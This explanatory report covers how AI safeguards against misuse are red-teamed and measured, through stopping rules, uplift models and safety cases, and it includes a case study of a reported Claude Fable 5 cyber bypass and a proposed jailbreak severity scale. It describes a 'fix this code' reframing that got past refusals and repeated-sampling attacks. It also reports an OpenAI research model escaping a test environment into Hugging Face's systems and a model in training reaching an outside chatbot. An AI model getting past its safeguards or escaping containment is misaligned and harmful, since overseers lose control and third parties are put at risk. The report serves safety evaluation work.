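TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But its TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% for one system and 90% and 30% for the other, so the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. Testers therefore need to measure the judge's errors separately for each system and each type of attack.

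The requests also have to be harmful. One widely cited evaluation included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the evaluation's ten requests about political activities.

FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' models comes closer to meeting these conditions than any comparison of the companies' own figures would.

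### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A clean result is more informative if testers also know how close each attempt came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour when sent once. Researchers can calculate this chance for a specified harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

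Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They found that −ln p, where p is the highest probability among n queries, tends to shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the pattern continues, it will fall to 3.1 at 10,000 queries and 2.0 at 100,000, or probabilities of about 5% and 13%. In practice, they fitted the trend to the ten highest values in the test set.

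Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten can still be the difference between one harmful answer a week and more than one a day.

The forecasts also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt, and they checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Most of their experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, although a model can express the same information in many ways.

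Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) addressed that last problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They made a deliberately unsafe version of a model, sampled its answers, and counted each one according to how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate a risk of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

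They also found that a model that refuses a harmful request once may still answer it if asked many more times. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of 313 undisguised harmful requests when asked once, but after 10,000 tries per request, it had answered 74% of them at least once. Innocent rewording of one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in seven million to one in 700.

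Other researchers have studied how risk grows when an attacker keeps trying. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets the chance of success vary between requests, since a single average would hide the difference between easy and hard ones. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that, contrary to earlier work, success rates under repeated attempts don't follow a fixed power law. It also found that a small set of prompts can distort the trend, because its few hardest prompts dominate the results. Its experiments used medium-sized open-weight models, so the pattern may differ for the strongest commercial ones.

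Automated red-teaming is good at finding rare failures, but it doesn't show how rare they are, because it deliberately favours prompts that work. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) try to find such failures and also estimate their probability. Their method needs only a model's answers. It moves step by step towards more severe behaviour and records the probability of each step. So far they have applied it to excessively long or repetitive output rather than dangerous help, and the probabilities apply to artificial prompts, not to real use.

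Williams and colleagues forecast behaviour in real use instead. They took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed at least 1.5-fold, their method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a conventional set of difficult prompts. The method's largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate. It reflects what ordinary users do, and a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could include extra risky conversations and then adjust the estimate to account for them.

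## How much red-teaming is enough?

No number of failed attacks proves that a safeguard is unbreakable, so at some point a developer has to stop testing and decide whether to release the model. Proposed rules for when to stop range from a fixed number of hours of testing to a numerical estimate of the harm the released model would add.

### Counting hours

The simplest rule is a quota, say 1,000 hours of testing or 100,000 queries before each release. A regulator could check it against usage logs, and a company rushing a release couldn't cut testing short unnoticed. But the value of an hour of testing depends heavily on who does it. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. A thousand beginners who each tried for an hour would meet the 1,000-hour quota and might find nothing. A quota of queries is even weaker, because a script can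 send them all overnight.

A quota also rewards testers for filling the time. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) warn that red-teamers may get bored and stop looking for new attacks. They would pay contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for evading the safeguards, and drop those who do much worse than the others.

A minimum number of hours could still help outside evaluators, who often get too little time, as Charnock and colleagues found. But meeting that minimum wouldn't show that the evaluators had done good work.

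### Waiting for new finds to dry up

Another rule is to stop when testers no longer find anything new. If the number of distinct flaws found rises quickly and then levels off, there are probably few left. But this reasoning fails if all the testers think alike.

Suppose a classifier has 32 flaws. Rewording prompts can reveal 16 of them, and only automated search can reveal the other 16. One team only rewords prompts, and each week it finds half of the remaining flaws that rewording can reveal. A second team of the same size puts half its people on each method, and each week it finds about 29% of the remaining flaws of each kind. The table shows the results, rounded to whole flaws.

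| Week | Everybody rewords: new flaws | Total | Mixed team: new flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 24 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 2 | 26 |
| 6 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 28 |

In week 6 the like-minded team finds nothing and stops, with half of the flaws still undiscovered. The mixed team has missed only four, but it would have to continue because it is still finding two a week. A developer who compared the two curves would therefore trust the like-minded team's result more, even though that team missed more flaws.

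Statistics can only partly solve this problem. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw by dividing the number of flaws reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If a team has filed 200 reports and only two flaws have been reported exactly once, the chance is about 1%. But this estimate applies only to further reports from similar testers, not to those from a newcomer with a different method.

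Anthropic's experience with its classifiers fits this pattern, since outside experts with automated tools fully broke a version that its bounty hunters had not fully broken. A lack of new finds is therefore better evidence if the developer then brings in people who work differently and they also find nothing. Clymer and colleagues recommend combining specialist contractors with a public bounty partly to get this variety.

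### Matching the expected attacker

A developer could instead stop when testers with at least as much skill and money as the expected attacker have tried and failed to get past the safeguards. This requires a specific description of the attacker. Clymer and colleagues, for example, consider a novice with little or no relevant experience and a budget of less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

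Their red team gets everything the novice could get, including other AI models, a cash budget and jailbreaks sold on black markets. It also has advantages the novice lacks, because the developer hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, lets them attempt the harmful requests in any order and gives them a score for each answer. The contractors are not allowed to own shares in the company, because they would lose money if they found a flaw that delayed the release.

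If these testers fail, a novice working alone would probably fail too, at least at first. But after release, many more people look for jailbreaks, and some publish what they find. The novice then only has to copy a method that someone much more skilled invented. So the developer needs a safety margin, such as testers who are far more skilled than the expected attacker or have much more time. Nobody has established how large this margin should be.

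The rule is also of little use against states. A company can hire people more skilled than a lone extremist, but it can hardly match the staff and patience of a large intelligence service.

GovAI's proposal, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, outlines "safeguard levels", which would combine results for all of a product's safeguards, including access controls and monitoring. Evaluators could use the levels to judge whether those safeguards are adequate against a particular threat actor. This would make it easier to compare how well different companies match their safeguards to attackers.

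The levels are still a sketch, but GovAI also makes seven recommendations that companies could follow now. Besides reporting on each major deployment separately, companies would:

- test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and publish the results for each category of biological risk, together with the rate of false positives
- report in a standard form how easily testers got past the safeguards, and how well the model performed once they had
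- specify how safeguards must become stronger as a model gives more uplift, even if it stays within the same capability tier
- report how they reassess and update safeguards after new findings
- give vetted researchers access to more capable models, with extra oversight wherever they relax the restrictions

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents one candidate for a shared benchmark. BioTIER measures coverage (whether models refuse dangerous biology requests without also blocking harmless ones), not robustness to attack. To set a safeguard level, GovAI or a standards body would also have to decide how many hours of expert attack a safeguard should withstand for each type of attacker.

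### Measuring what an attacker gains

The hours spent on red-teaming, the new vulnerabilities found and the attacks that failed all help show how hard a safeguard is to break, but not how much an attacker could do after breaking it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-teaming exercises end as soon as the model produces harmful content. Reports on these exercises rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could have done using a search engine.

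Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want uplift to become a core measure of AI safety. They propose experiments with at least three conditions. Some participants work on a task with ordinary tools, others also have the AI model, and the model attempts the same task by itself. The last condition shows whether people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. The uplift ratio is

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

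If 2% of unaided participants complete the task and 10% of those with the model do, the ratio U is 5. To measure the effect of a jailbreak, researchers could give participants the jailbroken model. A jailbreak that leaves U close to 1 would matter much less than one that raises it to 5, even if both got the same number of forbidden answers from the model.

These experiments need many people. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be dangerous, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. By the standard formula, a study needs about 220 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 10%. If a study finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to test separately whether any effect is small enough to be acceptable, because a study with too few people can miss a large effect.

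The ratio has its own weaknesses. A rise in the success rate from 0.01% to 0.05% gives the same U as a rise from 10% to 50%, though the second is far more dangerous. If no unaided participant succeeds, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. But in a small study, an infinite U can be due to chance. If none of 20 unaided people succeed and 10 of 20 assisted people do, the true unaided success rate could still be as high as 14%, which would put U below 4.

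A large study can also take months, by which time the developer may have released a newer model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past experiments to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Researchers would then repeat the human study only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift exceeds a set limit. Researchers also have to use harmless substitute tasks, since they can't ask people to build a weapon, and success on a substitute may not predict success on the real task.

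### Turning red-team effort into a risk estimate

A safety case can connect the effort needed to break a safeguard with the harm that follows. Safety cases come from other safety-critical industries, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of them from a British defence standard. It distinguishes safety cases based on what a model can't do from those based on the measures controlling it.

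The AI Security Institute's example, which Clymer and colleagues set out in full, is of the second type. In it, a hypothetical developer has found that its model would be dangerous without safeguards, and wants to show that its safeguards keep the expected large-scale harm below a limit.

The developer begins with the red team:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need.
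2. Testers try to get them answered, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer).
3. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards.
4. It adds time for account bans. Actually banning testers would interrupt the search, so it tells them when they would have lost their account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new one.
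5. It combines the curves and extends them to estimate how long an attacker would need for any number of requests.

This estimate then goes into an "uplift model", along with several other inputs:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red team, including the test of account bans |
| Chance of success with the unguarded model, for a given amount of time | Experts, using capability tests |
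| Useful requests per day | Experts, using capability tests |
| Chance of success without the AI model, for a given amount of time | Experts |
| Number of attempts per year | Experts |
| How long attackers are willing to keep trying | Experts |
| Damage per successful attack | Experts |

The output is the expected harm per year that the guarded model adds to what would have happened without it. For each situation,

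expected harm = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

The average takes into account how long different attackers persist. Safeguards lower it by making the work slower. If an attacker needs answers to r requests, can use Q answers a day and spends E(r) days evading safeguards, then

chance of success with the guarded model after r ÷ Q + E(r) days = chance with the unguarded model after r ÷ Q days

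For example, 60 requests at two a day take 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, an attacker with the guarded model needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success.

To see how this leads to a decision, suppose there are ten attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Suppose also that attackers who finish the work succeed 10% of the time and the others never succeed. These figures and those in the table are invented, and a real model would have to be much more detailed.

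| | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 180 | 5% | 0.05 | $50 million |
| Unguarded model | 30 | 60% | 0.60 | $600 million |
| Guarded model | 90 | 15% | 0.15 | $150 million |

The guarded model adds $100 million of expected harm a year. If the developer's limit is $200 million, it can release the model.

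The same calculation shows how much red-teaming is enough. The limit allows total expected harm of up to $250 million, so no more than 25% of attackers may persist long enough to finish. If 25% would keep going for 70 days, the safeguards have to add at least 40 days to the 30 days of work. The developer can stop the pre-release tests once it has good evidence that the safeguards add that much time. Further testing is worthwhile only if it might bring the estimate below 40 days.

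### The weakest assumption

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and admit that some are false, though they think developers can err on the side of caution in each. One is that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. Another is that attempts are independent, which fails if attackers share a jailbreak. The developer also has to assume that its requests represent what attackers would ask. This is harder to justify where there are many routes to harm, as in cybersecurity.

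But the weakest assumption is probably that experts can estimate how attackers behave. A red team can measure how long it takes to get past a classifier, but not how many people will attempt a mass attack next year or how long they will persist, and such attacks are too rare to provide much data. If 40% of attackers in the example above, rather than 15%, would persist for 90 days, the added harm would be $350 million, well above the limit, even though the red team's result was the same.

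Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally better than no model. It at least shows which guesses the decision depends on, so outsiders can dispute them. Cautious estimates reduce the danger of releasing an unsafe AI model, but if every input is pessimistic, the developer may keep raising false alarms.

### Testing after release

Because new jailbreaks keep appearing after release, Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer follow three policies. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps red-teaming the released model, with testers who may search for months and use anything that appears online. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, it must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

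The developer also pays bounties for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. It retrains its model and classifiers on new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to check whether a one-month deadline is short enough. The risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still had to do the rest of the work. The three-month result depends on the numbers the researchers chose, and they describe the one-month deadline as arbitrary. A month would be too slow if a jailbreak allowed someone to cause serious harm within a few days.

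Testing after release therefore can't replace testing before it. Before release, a developer most needs to rule out attacks that could cause serious harm faster than it could respond. A developer that can detect misuse and restrict access within hours can leave more to later testing than one that needs a month. A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on fixing problems later.

### How OpenAI uses safety cases

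OpenAI began moving towards safety cases in autumn 2026, after one of its research models escaped from an isolated test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities bring unexpected behaviour, which makes AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

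In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended safety cases from training to release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release.

OpenAI's reviews cover more than the AI Security Institute's example, in which Clymer and colleagues ask whether customers could misuse a model. OpenAI also has to show that the model won't cause harm by itself, for instance by escaping during training. In that case there is no human attacker whose patience experts could estimate, so the uplift model wouldn't work without major changes.

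OpenAI has some evidence of how quickly it can respond. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September in which a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a badly configured network service. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Most of the delay in September came after detection, so this system should help a great deal if somebody gives the order promptly.

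The company also uses teams of its strongest models to attack its isolated environments continually, so this red-teaming has no planned end. People outside the company mainly have difficulty judging whether the evidence in a safety case is good enough. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors could make the reviews more credible, especially if they are allowed to publish findings that OpenAI disagrees with.

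### What more testing costs

The most visible drawback of more red-teaming is delay. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it fell just short of the bar for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The problem was the model's alignment rather than its safeguards against misuse, but a failed safeguard test could delay a release too. OpenAI accepts that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases, and says it gives the company more confidence to proceed, EconoTimes reported.

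A delay also makes security teams outside the company wait longer for a model that could help them find and fix flaws. Open-weight models have been matching closed ones in cyber abilities within four to seven months, so two extra months of testing could use up much of the period when a leading model's safeguards matter most. Both are reasons to start testing early in development rather than to test less.

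Paying testers may be one of the smaller costs of red-teaming. Anthropic paid $95,000 for its first classifier bounty, or about $20 for each of the estimated 4,720 hours. Specialists at $200 an hour would have cost about $944,000 for the same time, which is a large sum for a university but not for a leading AI company. Such a company is more likely to run short of people who understand both a dangerous field and how to attack a model than of money. The AI Security Institute's example requires threat experts, a main red team, a second team to test account bans and staff who can respond within a month.

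Testers may also learn dangerous information from a successful jailbreak, especially when the questions are realistic. A developer can use harmless substitute questions, but testers may find the answers online and so recognise a correct reply more easily than a real attacker would. Clymer and colleagues consider giving testers the correct answers in advance, which makes the test harder for the safeguards to pass. With real questions about weapons, however, this would give testers the information the safeguards are meant to protect.

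Some tests are also illegal. An attacker might use criminal methods to get a new account after a ban, but a contractor can't, so experts have to estimate how much time those methods would save. The designs of uplift studies can also be risky because they can reveal which steps of an attack are hardest. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes to keep these designs in access-controlled archives and have independent reviewers check the methods before a study begins.

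## What happened when a bypass was found after thousands of hours of testing?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days later the company took the model offline for every customer, because the US government had learned of one narrow bypass and imposed export controls. Anthropic, officials and outside experts disagreed about how serious the bypass was and had no shared way to measure its severity.

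### From release to withdrawal

In the month before the release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on cyber safeguards. Its own testers, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations then tried to bypass those safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the total testing time as thousands of hours but doesn't break it down by tester. At launch, the company warned that people would find narrow jailbreaks and would probably find a universal one eventually.

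Outsiders immediately began testing Fable 5. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for flaws in AI systems, runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8, but only 11 on Fable 5. The true number for Fable 5 may be higher because 0DIN lost access before it finished testing. The count also doesn't distinguish trivial jailbreaks from serious ones.

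A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator also announced a jailbreak and published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that Pliny had only stopped the model from refusing and that the separate classifiers still worked. Anthropic added that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information from public sources. Hall thought this jailbreak caused the government's order, but Anthropic and most news reports point to researchers at Amazon.

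Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She describes the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5, Mythos 5 and an Opus model to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. Through several manual steps, they then turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

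Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

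The government and Anthropic describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that forbade it to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

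US export rules treat giving a foreigner access as an export, even inside the country, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everybody.

The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters note that Lutnick kept the right to require a licence again.

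### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic's defence rests on the "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. After the redeployment, Anthropic published the four categories into which the classifiers sort cyber requests:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
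| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, though the margin catches some |

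A wider margin makes more jailbreaks harmless, because someone who gets just past the classifiers' boundary still has to cross the rest of the margin to reach anything dangerous. But CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that Fable 5 refused so much routine defensive work on its first day that security professionals joked about it.

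Anthropic says Amazon's bypass falls within the margin. Most of the findings fit there, because the researchers got Fable 5 to find and repair flaws that were already known or fairly simple. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because Anthropic's own list puts exploit development under high-risk dual use. It is hard to classify partly because proving that a repair works often requires a script that triggers the flaw, which a defender may call a test and an official may call an attack.

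Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models to show that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration reproduced it, including the small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They wrote that several other models could do this kind of code review, and that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

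This is strong evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique. The researchers had used code with known or planted flaws, and a weaker model can match Fable 5 on easy code even if the same request would get much more from Fable 5 on hard code. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't report testing this directly by applying the technique to code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. The open letter doesn't settle the question either, because Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories hadn't yet read the report.

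The government has given its side mostly through unnamed officials. They told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security, and that other companies' models posed no such threat because they were below Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic overconfident and said the government would never have imposed the controls if the company had fixed the bypass or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

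Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest on-the-record account in July. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's testing institute. He also said that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require such a review.

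The government doesn't appear to have published that evaluation. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. Officials could accept this and still think that a model as capable as Mythos was too dangerous to release with any safeguard that had a known bypass. But they would then be objecting to the model's abilities, which the government knew about before the release.

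Amazon has revealed the least. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Amazon didn't confirm that it had tested Fable 5 for jailbreaks and said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

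Other disputes may also have influenced the order. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and officials were unhappy about how many organisations it had given access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was even released. If that is right, Amazon's finding prompted the order but was not its only cause, and the case is a poor guide to how governments will treat the next narrow jailbreak.

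### What the repair cost

Anthropic's improved classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker. But the 99% figure covers only this known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block someone who knew about it and looked for a different wording.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figure, if right, shows that a meaningful fix for the technique was possible. But she was largely right about the effect on defenders, since Anthropic acknowledged the extra false positives. In July, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while their adversaries carry on.

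A developer can also narrow a safety margin again. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

### Why the testers' clean result still stood

Amazon found a narrow bypass, which Anthropic had told everyone to expect. Amazon didn't find a universal jailbreak, and the testers had reported that they couldn't find one either. Nearly every safeguard, strong or weak, probably has a narrow bypass, so by Kaur's reasoning about likelihood ratios, finding one barely changes the odds that the safeguard is weak.

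The speed of the discovery is less surprising given how many people had access to the model. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If only one in 10,000 of 100 million users spent an hour trying to get past the classifiers, they would add 10,000 hours of testing, probably more than all the red teams did before the release. Most would be less skilled than the professionals, but they would try a much wider variety of requests.

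The simplicity of the request is more troubling. Programmers ask models to fix code all day, so a thorough test of the classifiers' coverage should have included that request. Either the testers never tried it on code with security flaws, or they did and considered the result acceptable. Anthropic doesn't say which. If they accepted it, a written record of the bypasses Anthropic had decided to tolerate, and why, would have given it a much better answer on 12 June than an argument put together within hours. A threshold agreed in advance with the government, of the kind a stopping rule needs, would have helped both sides.

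One case can't show how often heavily tested safeguards fail. This one is also unrepresentative, because people remember it for the government's reaction. 0DIN's eleven jailbreaks led to no separate order. The British institute's testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which is a more serious kind of finding, and OpenAI still released the model in July. According to Thomas and colleagues, the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, but it isn't clear whether jailbreaks were the reason. The case also can't show whether criminals would have used Amazon's technique to do harm, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after only three days.

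Later tests have mostly favoured Anthropic. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in late July, reported that Fable 5 had withstood FAR.AI's fixed attacks. Contractors found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 in September. None seems to have become public for Fable 5.2 either, but Anthropic released that model only in November. A lack of public reports is also weak evidence, because many of the people best placed to find a jailbreak have signed agreements not to talk about it.

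### A scale for severity

On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic said it was drafting a common scale for grading jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Security engineers already have one for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which helps them decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any security problem nobody can fully solve needs such a scale.

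Anthropic soon published a draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of attack does it work? | A single flaw | Many targets and techniques |
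| Ease of weaponization | How much work and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

The sum of the scores gives a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders may raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer can't block it soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

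The draft's appendix applies the scale to an example in which a jailbroken model finds the Log4Shell flaw. In the present-day version, the jailbreak rates CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero. Two versions set in December 2021 rate as more severe.

On this scale, Amazon's bypass would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, even though the technique was simple and soon public. Officials who believed it opened up Mythos's special abilities would rate its capability gain higher and assign it a higher level. Much of the June dispute is therefore about the size of that gain, which testers can investigate. The scale doesn't determine who should investigate it, or which level would justify taking a model off the market.

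Because the baseline moves, the same jailbreak scores lower as weaker models improve, even though an attacker who uses it can do just as much damage. If every leading model were easy to break, a jailbreak of any one of them would score close to zero. That score would be reasonable for deciding how urgently one company should act, but it would understate the total danger.

Adding up the axes can also give a less dangerous jailbreak the higher score. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that helps only novices, and only a little, but is very broad, easy to use and public might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. One that gives experts major help with a few kinds of attack, but takes skill to use and is secret, might score 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7. The second could be more dangerous if a capable group had it. Graders can correct for this by raising the level, but then the result depends on their judgement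 again.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale, also modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These three correspond closely to the first three axes of CJS. Ferreira's list has no separate counterpart to discoverability, though the Forum may count it under ease of deployment. The more important difference is probably who backs each scale. Anthropic drafted CJS with partners that didn't publicly include OpenAI, whereas OpenAI belongs to the Forum, so a jailbreak that affects both companies' models might now get the same grade from each.

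### Where to report a jailbreak

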